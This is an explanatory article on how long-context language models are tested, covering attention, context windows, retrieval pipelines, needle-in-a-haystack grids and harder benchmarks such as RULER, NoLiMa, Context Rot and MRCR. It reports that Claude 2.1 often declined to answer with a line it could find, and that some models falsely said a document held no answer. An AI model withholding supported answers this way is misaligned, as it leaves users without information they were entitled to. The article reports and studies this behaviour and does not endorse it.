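# Needle-in-a-haystack tests, the loss of information in the middle of long inputs, and Summary of a Haystack

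## What a language model does with a long input

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. Much of its practical use depends on long inputs. For example, a user may paste in a contract, a set of scientific papers or the record of a long conversation and want an answer based on that material. The leading models of 2026 accept inputs the length of several novels. This limit is listed in a model's specifications, but it is harder to find out whether the model's answer draws on the whole text, and researchers have built a number of tests for this since 2023. In the best-known one, the needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides one fact in a long text and asks the model for it. Other experimenters varied the position of the passage containing the answer and found that many models did worst when it was in the middle, which is called the lost-in-the-middle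 effect. Summary of a Haystack, a broader test from 2024, asks the model to summarize what many documents report and cite its sources.

### Tokens and the context window

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words are split into several tokens. According to *Understand and count tokens*, in Google's documentation for its Gemini models, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. A million tokens is therefore about 700,000 words, or 1,500 to 3,000 pages depending on the layout. The model also generates its output one token at a time, and each new token depends on the input and the output so far.

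The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text used to train the model. The window has to hold the instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and attached documents, as well as the reply and any reasoning the model writes before it, so documents can't fill the whole window. OpenAI's specification page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a single allowance of 1,048,576 tokens for input, reasoning and output together. Anthropic's interface returns an error when the input alone is too long for a Claude model, but it gives no such warning when the input fits, even if the answer ignores half of it.

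Windows of this size are recent. Developers often trained earlier models with windows of only 512 to 2,048 tokens, according to *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The research group Epoch AI has tabulated the growth since then. In June 2023 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had a standard window of about 4,000 tokens. Anthropic's Claude 2 reached 100,000 a month later, and Claude 2.1 reached 200,000 in November. In *Context Rot*, a report from the company Chroma, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) credit Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with the first million-token window, in early 2024. Meta's Llama 4 Scout came out in April 2025 with an advertised window of ten million. Epoch AI estimates that the longest windows grew about 30-fold a year over the two years to June 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 10-fold to 50-fold.

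That pace did not last. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the overview page for a model released that September, lists a context window of a million tokens, which Gemini had reached more than two years before. In the meantime, windows of that size became ordinary and in some cases cheaper to use. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced that a request of 900,000 tokens would cost the same per token as one of 9,000.

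### How attention works

Most language models are Transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Its central operation is attention, the step that passes information from one token to another.

At each stage of the computation the model holds a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for every token. From this vector it computes three more: a query, a key and a value. The query works roughly like a search term, the keys like the labels on a row of folders, and the values like the folders' contents. To update the token at position $i$, the model compares its query with the key of every token up to and including that position, turns the resulting scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values:

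$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key. A large product $q_i\cdot k_j$ means a close match. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one.

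Because the weights sum to one, a longer input leaves less weight for each token on average. Suppose that one earlier token holds the answer and that its score is 10 points above the score of every other token. It receives about 96% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, but only about 2% among a million. To receive 96% among a million, it would need a lead of about 17 points. A model could learn to produce such a lead, and real models do not depend on one average. They compute many averages side by side, in units called heads, and stack the results in layers. (The 2017 model had eight heads in each attention step and stacks of six layers.) Still, the arithmetic gives one reason why a model that picks out a sentence from a short text might miss it in a very long one.

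The condition $j\le i$ in the formula is causal masking, which means the computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones. Vaswani and colleagues implemented it by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Without the mask, a model learning to predict the next token could copy it from the training text. As a side effect, the model has to process documents without any information about a question that comes after them, as Liu and colleagues point out. Only the tokens of the question and the reply can combine information from both.

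Attention also requires a lot of computation. The model compares every token's query with the key of every earlier token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Going from 4,000 tokens to a million multiplies the length by 250 and the comparisons by 62,500. Faster hardware and better algorithms have offset part of this increase, and some designs avoid part of it by restricting which tokens certain layers can reach. According to the technical primer *Gemma 4*, Google's model of that name alternates layers that cover only a stretch of nearby tokens with layers that cover the entire input. In models like this, the formula above describes only the layers that cover the entire input, and fewer layers can use a distant fact directly to produce the answer.

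### How the model represents order

The formula does not include distance, so reordering the earlier key-value pairs would not change the average. In principle, then, attention can reach a token at the start of a long text as easily as one in the previous sentence. This is why Liu and colleagues call it "perhaps surprising" that position affects the answers at all.

A language model needs information about word order, so its designers add position encoding, extra numbers that mark where each token stands. *SELF* (2025), a paper on extending context windows, distinguishes two main types. Absolute encoding counts from the start of the text, and relative encoding uses the distance between two tokens. Vaswani and colleagues used absolute encoding, built from sine and cosine waves of different lengths, partly because they hoped it would let the model handle texts longer than any in its training.

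A text longer than those a model was trained on contains position numbers that did not occur in training, as *A Survey on Transformer Context Extension* (2025) explains. Much of the work on longer windows addresses this problem, often by modifying rotary position embedding, a widely used encoding that rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Developers had extended the windows of two of the models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2023. For LongChat-13B, they took a model with a window of 2,048 tokens, compressed its rotary encoding, and trained it further on sequences of 16,384 tokens. They trained MPT-30B-Instruct first on a trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048 and then on 50 billion tokens in sequences of 8,192. Its advertised window was 8,192 tokens, but it was trained on about twenty times as much text at the shorter length, so it might plausibly handle short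 inputs better than long ones.

### Reading everything, or searching first

Someone who wants an answer from a large body of text can use a language model in two ways. The simpler is to put all of the text into the context window along with the question, which researchers call the full-context setting. This works only if the text fits, and the model has to find the relevant parts itself.

The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a search step selects passages and the model answers from those alone. A typical pipeline first cuts the collection into short passages. A search system, called the retriever, scores each passage for relevance to the question and returns the best few. A reranker may then reorder these or drop some of them. Finally, the language model, called the generator, writes an answer using the question and the remaining passages. Liu and colleagues,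 who call the generator the "reader", built a simple version with no reranker. Their retriever picked passages of at most 100 tokens from Wikipedia, and they pasted these into the model's input.

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for the whole request once the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. An input of the maximum size therefore costs about $18 per question, compared with two cents for twenty passages of 100 tokens. Repeated questions about the same text cost much less if the user stores the processed input. The model must also process the entire input before it can begin to answer, which can take more than two minutes at full length, according to AI Central's newsletter article *The million token models*.

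However, a retrieval pipeline can fail before the model runs. If the retriever misses the passage that holds the answer, the generator never receives it. Some questions, such as a request for the main disagreements across a hundred interviews, also have no single passage to find. A long context window looks most attractive in these cases, provided that the model uses what is in it. RAG also depends on this to some extent, because a cautious designer passes on dozens of passages to avoid missing the right one, so the generator still has a long input.

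### Does the model use all of it?

A language model may not use all of a text, even when the text fits in its context window. Anthropic warns developers in its guide that "accuracy and recall degrade" as token count grows. The decline varies widely between models and tasks. Epoch AI took two tests of long inputs, one on understanding stories and one on finding a particular passage in a conversation, and estimated the input length at which each model's accuracy falls to 80%.

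| Model | Release | Context window (tokens) | Estimated length at 80% accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,900 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 460 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,400 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 877,000 |

Window size is almost useless for predicting the figures in the last column. OpenAI's o3 had a fiftieth of Llama 4 Scout's window but kept 80% accuracy on inputs about 270 times as long. The estimates are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to the scores. The story test stopped at 192,000 tokens, so the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is partly an extrapolation. The estimates also depend heavily on the task. On a harder version of the conversation test, with seven misleading passages instead of one, the same Gemini model scored above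 80% only on inputs of about 8,000 tokens. The best models of September 2026 get nearly full marks on that harder test at a million tokens, so the table is best read as a record of how much longer a model's window could be in 2025 than the inputs it could handle accurately.

It is hard to measure how well a model uses its input. A model may answer correctly from what it learned in training. Chroma's researchers also note that longer tests tend to be harder, so a fall in scores may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than the length of the input. They therefore kept the task the same and varied only the amount of text around it. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester similarly controls the fact, its position and the amount of surrounding text. This makes a failure easy to interpret, but a success shows only that the model can find one sentence when asked.

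To isolate the effect of position, Liu and colleagues changed only the order of the documents. The question and the correct answer stayed the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the order. They proposed that anyone who claims a model uses long inputs robustly should show that its accuracy differs very little between the best and worst positions. This seems right as a minimum, but a model that did equally badly at every position would also meet this standard.

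Moving documents around within the input can show that position matters, but not why. To explain the effect, theorists analyse parts of the Transformer, such as the causal mask and the position encoding, and work out which positions each part favours. Their results hold for simplified models, so experiments are needed to measure how strong the effect is in a commercial model.

Summarisation is closer to what people want from a long window, but it is difficult to score because someone has to know what a good summary of several hundred pages would contain. Summary of a Haystack deals with this by constructing the documents and planting in them the statements that a summary should report. This provides an answer key, but the text is artificial. Studies of complete RAG pipelines use more natural material and give up some control. In Liu and colleagues' reordering experiment exactly one document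 contained the answer, whereas a real search may return several that do, or none, and a wrong answer may then come from the retriever or the generator.

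## The needle-in-a-haystack test

### The passkey test

A forerunner of the needle-in-a-haystack test appeared in May 2023 in *Landmark Attention* (Mohtashami and Jaggi, 2023), which introduced a new form of attention. The method divides the input into short blocks and puts a special "landmark" token at the end of each. The model scores the landmarks first and then uses only the best-scoring blocks. Mohtashami and Jaggi added this mechanism to LLaMA 7B, which Meta had trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, and built the test to show that the model could now retrieve information from much further back.

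Mohtashami and Jaggi hid a pass key, a random number between 1 and 50,000, in filler that repeated a few short sentences ("The grass is green. The sky is blue. The sun is yellow.") to reach the required length. The prompt began with a notice that important information was hidden in irrelevant text. It ended with a question about the pass key, followed by the first words of the answer, so the model only had to continue with the number. The first whole number in the output counted as the answer. They ran 50 trials at each length, with a new number and a new position each time. The ordinary LLaMA 7B found the key in inputs slightly longer than 2,048 tokens and failed completely beyond that. The landmark version still found it at 32,000 tokens.

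A random number makes a good needle, because the model can't get it from training and has almost no chance of guessing it. The repeated filler is a weaker choice. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) describes a design that stores its input in dictionaries, and tests it on the same five filler sentences. Once the filler has repeated 13 or 21 times after the needle, the dictionaries stop changing, so more filler doesn't change the answer. For a model like that, passing the test at a million tokens shows nothing more than passing it at a much shorter length.

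### Kamradt's protocol

In November 2023, days after OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 with a window of 128,000 tokens, the developer Greg Kamradt tested it with real prose as filler. The code he published, *Needle In A Haystack* (2023), automates the procedure:

1. Join essays by the investor Paul Graham, who writes mostly about start-ups, until the text reaches the chosen length.
2. Insert the needle at the chosen depth. Kamradt's needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as "the best thing to do in San Francisco".
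3. Give the model the whole text and ask: "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?"
4. Have a second language model compare the answer with the needle and score it.
5. Repeat for every combination of length and depth.

The result is a grid with a column for each input length and a row for each depth, usually coloured from green for a full score to red for zero. If a model fails beyond a certain length, the right-hand side of its grid is red at every depth. A horizontal red band means the model misses facts at one depth at every length. Isolated red cells are weaker evidence, because a cell is often based on only one or two trials.

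Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, present GPT-4's results at 15 input lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and 15 needle depths, for a total of 225 cells. GPT-4 scored below 100% in 27 of them and 0% in seven. In long inputs, its recall began to fall when the needle was between 10% and 50% depth, which covers most of the first half rather than just the exact middle. Kamradt ran the longer inputs twice, and nearly all of the intermediate scores are 55% or 65%. Two answers marked only right or wrong would average 0%, 50% or 100%, so the scoring must have included partial credit. A score of 65% therefore does not mean that GPT-4 found the needle in 65% of many trials.

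On 21 November Kamradt tested Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which has a window of 200,000 tokens, on a finer grid of 35 lengths and 35 depths. The model found facts at the very start and end of the text almost every time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo*. Accuracy began to slip at about 24,000 tokens and dropped sharply above about 90,000. Kamradt spaced the depths unevenly, and 20 of the 35 fall within the first or last tenth of the text, where Claude 2.1 did best. The grid therefore makes the weak region look smaller than it was, and an average over all cells would overstate the model's accuracy.

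### A replication with no failures

A user of OpenAI's developer forum soon repeated the GPT-4 test on long inputs only. *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K* reports 49 trials with the same needle, question and essays, one for each combination of seven lengths (60,000 to 120,000 tokens) and seven depths (20% to 80%). GPT-4 found the needle in all 49. When the user left the needle out, the model replied that it could not find the information, so its correct answers were not guesses.

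The difference is unlikely to be due to luck. If GPT-4 had failed in 12% of trials, the share of imperfect cells in Kamradt's whole grid, the chance of 49 successes in a row would have been about 1 in 500. The user suspected LangChain, a software library that Kamradt's code used to send prompts, and had called OpenAI's interface directly instead. But the user did not run the test both ways, so the cause is unknown. The replication also skipped depths between 10% and 20%, part of the region where Kamradt had found problems.

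A second round, at 90,000 to 120,000 tokens, used a needle about Amazon's revenue in 2022 and again produced no failures. This is weaker evidence because the figure was real and public, so GPT-4 may have known it from training.

### One added line and Claude 2.1

In December 2023, Anthropic responded to the Claude 2.1 results with a new version of the prompt that finished with one extra line, "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" (Willison, 2023, *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*). The line was written as the start of Claude's own reply, so the model had to continue from there. Claude 2.1's score on Anthropic's version of the test rose from 27% to 98%.

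According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs*, Anthropic attributed the failures to having trained Claude 2.1 to avoid answers that a document does not sufficiently support. A single unrelated remark about sandwiches in a collection of essays on start-ups gives an answer little support. When the model failed, it typically replied that "the essay does not provide a definitive answer", according to an excerpt from Anthropic's post in flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Claude Rated for Incorrect Answers and False Claims*. Anthropic saw the same behaviour when it planted a sentence declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" in a legal text. AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"* reports that the model did not have the same problem with sentences that belonged to the document.

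The jump to 98% means that Claude 2.1 could find the sentence in nearly all of the cases it had failed. A low score on this test therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost information. The score depends at least on whether the model can find the sentence and whether it will treat an out-of-place sentence as an answer. The added line may have helped with both, because it makes the model copy out a relevant sentence first.

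Anthropic's account is probably incomplete. In Kamradt's grid, Claude 2.1 answered almost perfectly when the needle was at the start or end of the text, even though the sentence fitted Graham's essays no better there. Caution about unsupported answers can't explain that difference by itself, so position must have mattered too. A needle score depends on both the model and the prompt, so a ranking of models based on a single prompt could change if one line of that prompt changed.

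### What a pass shows

Passing the test shows that the model can copy a sentence that shares words with the question and stands out from its surroundings. Kamradt's question and needle share the phrase "thing to do in San Francisco", and little else in the essays about start-ups resembles it. The needle therefore gets a much higher attention score than the filler, so even a great deal of filler takes little attention weight away from it.

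Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured how much accuracy depends on whether the filler contains statements similar to the needle. Each text contained a statement of the form "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the question asked for the code. With neutral filler, the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B was at least 96% accurate at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When Liu filled the same space with similar statements about randomly chosen nouns, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

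Nearly all of the fall in scores came from the random statements that gave the river a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens with no contradictory code, the five models that Liu tested still scored 97% to 100%. A text that gives two codes also has no single right answer, so replies marked wrong partly reflect a flaw in the question. The experiment does show that passing the test with neutral filler is very weak evidence that a model can handle documents that contradict themselves, such as successive drafts of a contract. All five models had at most three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and larger models may do better.

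A model can also pass the test because it was trained on similar tasks. *NeedleBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested InternLM2-7B-200K, an open model, on inputs of up to 200,000 tokens. The model scored about 99 out of 100 with one needle but only 19 when it had to report several. Li and colleagues attributed the drop to overfitting, because the training data contained single-needle tasks and the model often reported one needle and stopped.

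The standard test doesn't require a model to connect distant facts, count, or judge which parts of the text are important. A model could pass without using anything from Graham's essays, so passing is no evidence that it could summarise them. Versions with reworded questions, decoys or several needles are harder, though the best models of 2026 do very well on some of those too.

### A check on new attention designs

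The task is so easy that a failure can be more informative than a pass, which is the main reason engineers still use the test in 2026. Sparse attention, for example, saves computation by using only some of the earlier tokens. If it leaves out the tokens that hold the answer, that attention step cannot draw on them. A planted sentence reveals such losses with little effort, and the grid shows where in the text they occur.

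*HISA* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used the test in this way on DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model with sparse attention. The original model's indexer quickly scores the relevance of every earlier token and passes the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens to the attention step. Attention then takes little compute, but the indexer still has to score the whole text for every new token. HISA shortens this search by dividing the text into blocks, averaging the indexing keys in each block and scoring the averages. It then scores individual tokens only within the highest-scoring blocks. At 128,000 tokens, with blocks of 128 tokens and a quarter of them kept, the indexer would compute about 33,000 scores per new token instead of 128,000.

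Xu and colleagues compared three versions of the model on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, with needles at depths from 0% to 100%:

| Version of DeepSeek-V3.2 | How it selects earlier tokens | Needle results |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Scores every token | Near perfect at all lengths and depths |
| HISA | Scores blocks, then tokens in the best blocks | Close to the original, slightly worse at extreme lengths and depths |
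| Block-sparse baseline | Scores blocks and uses every token in the best ones | Clear losses, mostly in the middle of the text |

The researchers did no retraining, so the losses in the block-sparse version came from its method of selection. They also suggest how averaging over blocks can cause needle failures. A 20-token needle contributes less than a sixth of the average for a 128-token block, so the surrounding prose can outweigh it, and the block then scores too low to be kept. HISA has the same weakness in its first step, but it can keep more blocks because it discards unneeded tokens afterwards. Its first step also always keeps the first and last blocks, which protects a needle at either edge of the text. An engineering shortcut can therefore produce a red middle in a needle grid, even if the model otherwise finds the needle at every depth.

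In the same study, the block-sparse version averaged 49.5 on LongBench, a collection of more realistic long-text tasks, against 51.1 for the original. An engineer who saw only those averages might have accepted the loss in exchange for speed. The needle grid made the fault easier to see and showed where it occurred. But needle results alone can also mislead, since a design can do visibly worse on them and lose little on ordinary tasks.

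*Training-Free Hashing-Based Attention via Binary Principal Components* (2026) uses the grid similarly on two other open models. Sparse methods that cannot adapt their selection to the question failed at particular depths, while the paper's method found the needle almost everywhere.

The value of such checks depends on the number of trials. *Hierarchical Global Attention (HGA)* (2026) reports 100% accuracy for a new design at 64,000 tokens from three trials, at depths of 25%, 50% and 75%. A design that found the needle half the time would pass all three trials one time in eight.

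Even a full grid can miss a fault if its depths are too far apart. The DeepSeek-V4 models save memory by compressing small groups of neighbouring tokens, with a new group starting every four tokens. In *Periodic Weak Spots*, Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026) suspected that a fact's position relative to these groups mattered. They filled 128,000 tokens with 16,000 pairs of keys and values, asked for the value of one key near the middle, and shifted the text one token at a time. Accuracy rose and fell in step with the compression, with a gap of up to 40 percentage points between the best and worst positions. Kamradt's 15 depths are thousands of tokens apart in a text of that length, and averaging over them would hide the pattern. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend repeating retrieval tests with the input shifted by a few tokens.

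## Harder search tests: reworded facts, decoys and several needles

Kamradt's test is easy in several ways. The needle repeats words from the question, nothing else in the text resembles it, and the text always contains exactly one needle. From 2024 on, researchers built versions that removed some of these advantages, and models with near-perfect scores on the original test often did badly on them. By the second half of 2026, the best models were also scoring well on one of the hardest versions.

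### Several needles

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, built a set of search tasks with more than one needle. Each needle links a label to a number, as in "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", so a program can generate as many as the tester wants. Three tasks use these sentences in different ways:

| Task | Planted label and number | Question asks for | Correct answer |
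|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-key | long-context: 12345; large-model: 54321 | The number for long-context | 12345 |
| Multi-value | long-context: 12345; long-context: 54321 | Every number for long-context | 12345 and 54321 |
| Multi-query | long-context: 12345; large-model: 54321 | The numbers for both labels | 12345 and 54321 |

In the multi-key task the second sentence is a distractor, and in the hardest version the whole haystack consists of such sentences. The multi-value and multi-query tasks test whether the model finds all the requested numbers. Small error rates add up, so a model with a 95% chance of finding each number, independently of the rest, would find all of them 81% of the time if there were four and 66% of the time if there were eight.

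Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples per task at each length. Nearly all the models scored almost perfectly with a single needle. They then averaged each model's scores on 13 tasks, which also included tracing, counting and question answering, and set the pass mark at the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, on 4,000 tokens. All 17 models had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half passed at 32,000. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro still passed at 128,000.

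The pass mark applies to an average, so it doesn't show how much of the decline came from the extra needles. But a closer look at one open model, Yi-34B, found that it often failed at search in long inputs, returning incomplete lists or the wrong item. The scoring was also lenient, because it checked only whether the right numbers appeared in the output. A reply that also listed the distractors would have lost no marks.

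### A needle that may be missing

In the standard test, the answer is always somewhere in the text, whereas a person searching a contract for a termination clause often doesn't know whether it has one. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) introduced this uncertainty to the RULER tasks by adding one sentence to the prompt: "If no such numbers exist, please answer 'none'." Its benchmark, ONERULER, also has a task in which "none" is correct, because the text contains four magic numbers but none of them belongs to the label in the question.

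The added sentence lowered accuracy even on the simplest task, where the number was always present. Accuracy fell most on long inputs, and a large share of the errors were false reports that the text held no answer. OpenAI's o3-mini-high was especially prone to this error. Its accuracy on English texts of 128,000 tokens averaged 67% across the search tasks.

As with Claude 2.1, a single line in the prompt changed the score a great deal. This is probably because a model that finds only a weak match for the needle will report it if it has to give some answer, but may choose "none" if the prompt offers that option. Scores without the option therefore overstate how well a model would do for someone who doesn't know whether the answer exists. A false "none" is also a serious error, since the user has no quotation to check and may stop looking.

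Kim and colleagues ran the tests in 26 languages. At 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, the models did best in Polish, averaging 88%. They averaged 83.9% in English, which came sixth, and 62.1% in Chinese. The gap between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest grew from 11 percentage points at 8,000 tokens to 34 at 128,000. This growth is more informative than the exact ranking, because each language had a single, different book as its haystack, and a language may have done well partly because its book made the needles easy to spot.

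### Questions that share no words with the needle

The NoLiMa benchmark, by Modarressi and colleagues (2025), takes its name from "No Literal Matching". In an item that Hong and colleagues quote, the needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum" and the question is "Which character has been to Helsinki?" Answering requires knowing that the Kiasma museum is in Helsinki and inferring that someone who lives next to it has been to the city. Another item, in *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), connects the Semper Opera House with Dresden in the same way.

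When the needle is linked to the question only by an association, such as Kiasma and Helsinki, its lead over the filler in attention score is probably smaller than if the two shared words, so less filler is enough to draw most of the attention weight away from it.

Small open models still do badly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, answered 36.7% of the questions correctly at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a question-answering task in the same study, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same lengths.

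A model can fail a NoLiMa question because it missed the sentence or because it lacks outside knowledge, such as where the museum is. Hong and colleagues point out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs require such knowledge. Missing knowledge could explain much of the low score at 4,000 tokens, but not the further fall at 32,000, where the questions need the same knowledge. The 2026 study also adjusted Qwen2.5-7B's rotary position encoding to suit each question, which raised its score at 4,000 tokens to 56.5%. Changing the position encoding adds no facts to the model, so the model probably already had the facts needed for many of the questions it had failed.

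*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) separates the causes more directly. It uses a version of NoLiMa with texts of up to a million characters and requires the model to cite the needle as well as answer, which exposes lucky guesses. Some texts contain a second planted sentence that contradicts common knowledge, so a model that relies on the text should answer differently from one that relies on its memory.

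### Chroma's *Context Rot* experiments

NoLiMa treats overlap in wording as all or nothing, although real questions range from near-quotations to vague paraphrases. Hong and colleagues studied this range, along with distractors and the choice of filler, in July 2025. They tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, but did not use every model in every experiment. For each combination of needle and haystack, they used eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. The models refused 69 of the study's 194,480 calls.

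The needle and the question stay the same as the filler grows, so the task itself gets no harder. In a test such as Graphwalks, by contrast, the model explores a network of linked points, and a longer input means a larger network. The stronger models found even vaguely worded needles in short texts, so Chroma's pairs of needles and questions were not too difficult in themselves.

**Similarity between needle and question.** The haystacks were Paul Graham's essays and a collection of research papers. For the essays the question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" For the papers it was about which fast reranker to use in scientific domains. Hong and colleagues wrote eight needles for each question, some close to its wording and some further away. To measure the closeness, they used embedding models, which turn a passage into a vector that represents its meaning,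 and computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the passages have little in common. The needles' scores, averaged over five embedding models, ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essays and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the papers. Accuracy fell as the input grew longer, and it fell faster for the less similar needles. The needle's position made no notable difference.

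**Distractors.** Hong and colleagues next took an easily found needle, in which the classmate's best advice was to write every week, and wrote four distractors that each changed one detail. In the first, the advice came from a professor. In the second, it was the classmate's worst advice, and in the third, it came from a high school classmate. In the fourth, the narrator no longer thought the advice was the best. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy and adding all four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer texts. Wrong answers most often came from the second and third distractors.

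Models from different developers failed in different ways. Claude models gave the fewest false answers, and Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often said they could find no answer. OpenAI's GPT models gave the most false answers, often confidently. An accuracy score counts giving no answer and giving a false one equally as failures, but the difference may matter more to a user than a few points of accuracy.

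*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) makes a common criticism of needle tests, that the needle is unrelated to the surrounding text and therefore easier to find. Chroma's results support this only in part. In Graham's essays, models found needles about rerankers more easily than needles about writing. In the research papers, the needle's topic made almost no difference. Chroma used only two haystacks, so it is hard to say which result is typical.

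Shuffling the sentences of the haystack had a more consistent effect: all 18 models did better on the shuffled text. Hong and colleagues had thought the needle might be harder to spot there, since it would no longer interrupt an argument. They suggest that the structure of a text affects attention, but they did not test this. A test that uses disconnected sentences as filler may therefore give a model a higher score than the model would get on ordinary prose.

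**Chat histories and copying.** The study also used 306 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark. Models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering raised both scores but did not close the gap, which was widest for the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 once replied that the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it gave both, which is the same error as a false "none" in ONERULER.

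In a final experiment, the models had to copy up to 10,000 repetitions of a word such as "apple", with one "apples" among them. All the models became less accurate as the text grew, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced strings that were not in the input. Because the output grows with the input, this experiment provides weaker evidence than the needle experiments about how well models read long texts.

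GPT-4.1, one of the models being tested, also graded the needle and chat answers. Hong and colleagues labelled about 500 needle answers and 600 chat answers by hand and revised the grading instructions until GPT-4.1's grades matched more than 99% of the labels. Agreement may be somewhat lower on new answers, because they used the same labels to revise the instructions and to measure agreement. Still, grading errors that are equally common at every input length would not produce a steady decline in scores as length increases.

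Chroma also sells retrieval software, so it benefits if customers believe that long inputs are unreliable. Others can check the scores because the company published its code and test sentences. Its commercial interest may matter more for the choice of tasks, since nearly all of them surround a small relevant passage with irrelevant text, which is where a retrieval system helps most.

The design also doesn't isolate length completely. Chroma chose writing advice as a topic because it is common in Graham's essays, so a longer haystack also contains more passages about writing. The researchers searched for passages that answered the question and found none, but related passages can still interfere with retrieval. Yinuo Liu's experiment with similar statements as filler suggests that this interference can matter far more than length. The decline in *Context Rot* probably comes from both length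 and related passages, and a user with a long document on one subject would face both as well.

### Choosing between near-identical requests

In multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), the decoys match the question almost perfectly. The test comes from *Michelangelo*, a 2024 paper by Kiran Vodrahalli and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The haystack is a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times among many others. At the end, the user asks the model to reproduce one particular reply. An example from LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* is "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs".

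In the eight-needle version, the conversation contains eight such replies, one target and seven decoys. A RULER task with eight needles, by contrast, may require all eight. A model that found all the tapir poems but ignored their order would pick the right one only one time in eight.

In 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, even Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on this test only with short inputs. In the first half of 2026, models still scored low on Google's own version of the test at a million tokens. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a summary of the model's properties and test results, reports scores of 26.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 26.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.6 Flash, from July, scored 54.0%.

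OpenAI has a separate version and reports scores for ranges of length. In March 2026 its GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). The software vendor CodingFleet gives 74.0% for the next model, GPT-5.5. The later scores come from OpenAI and from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*:

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
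|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 66.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 98.5% | 98.1% |

Meta doesn't say whose version it used, but its scores for GPT-5.6 Sol are identical to OpenAI's, so the rows are probably comparable. Part of the improvement may come from more reasoning before the answer. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, and Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 at a higher setting than 1.2. Extra reasoning could help because a model can list the tapir poems in order and then count.

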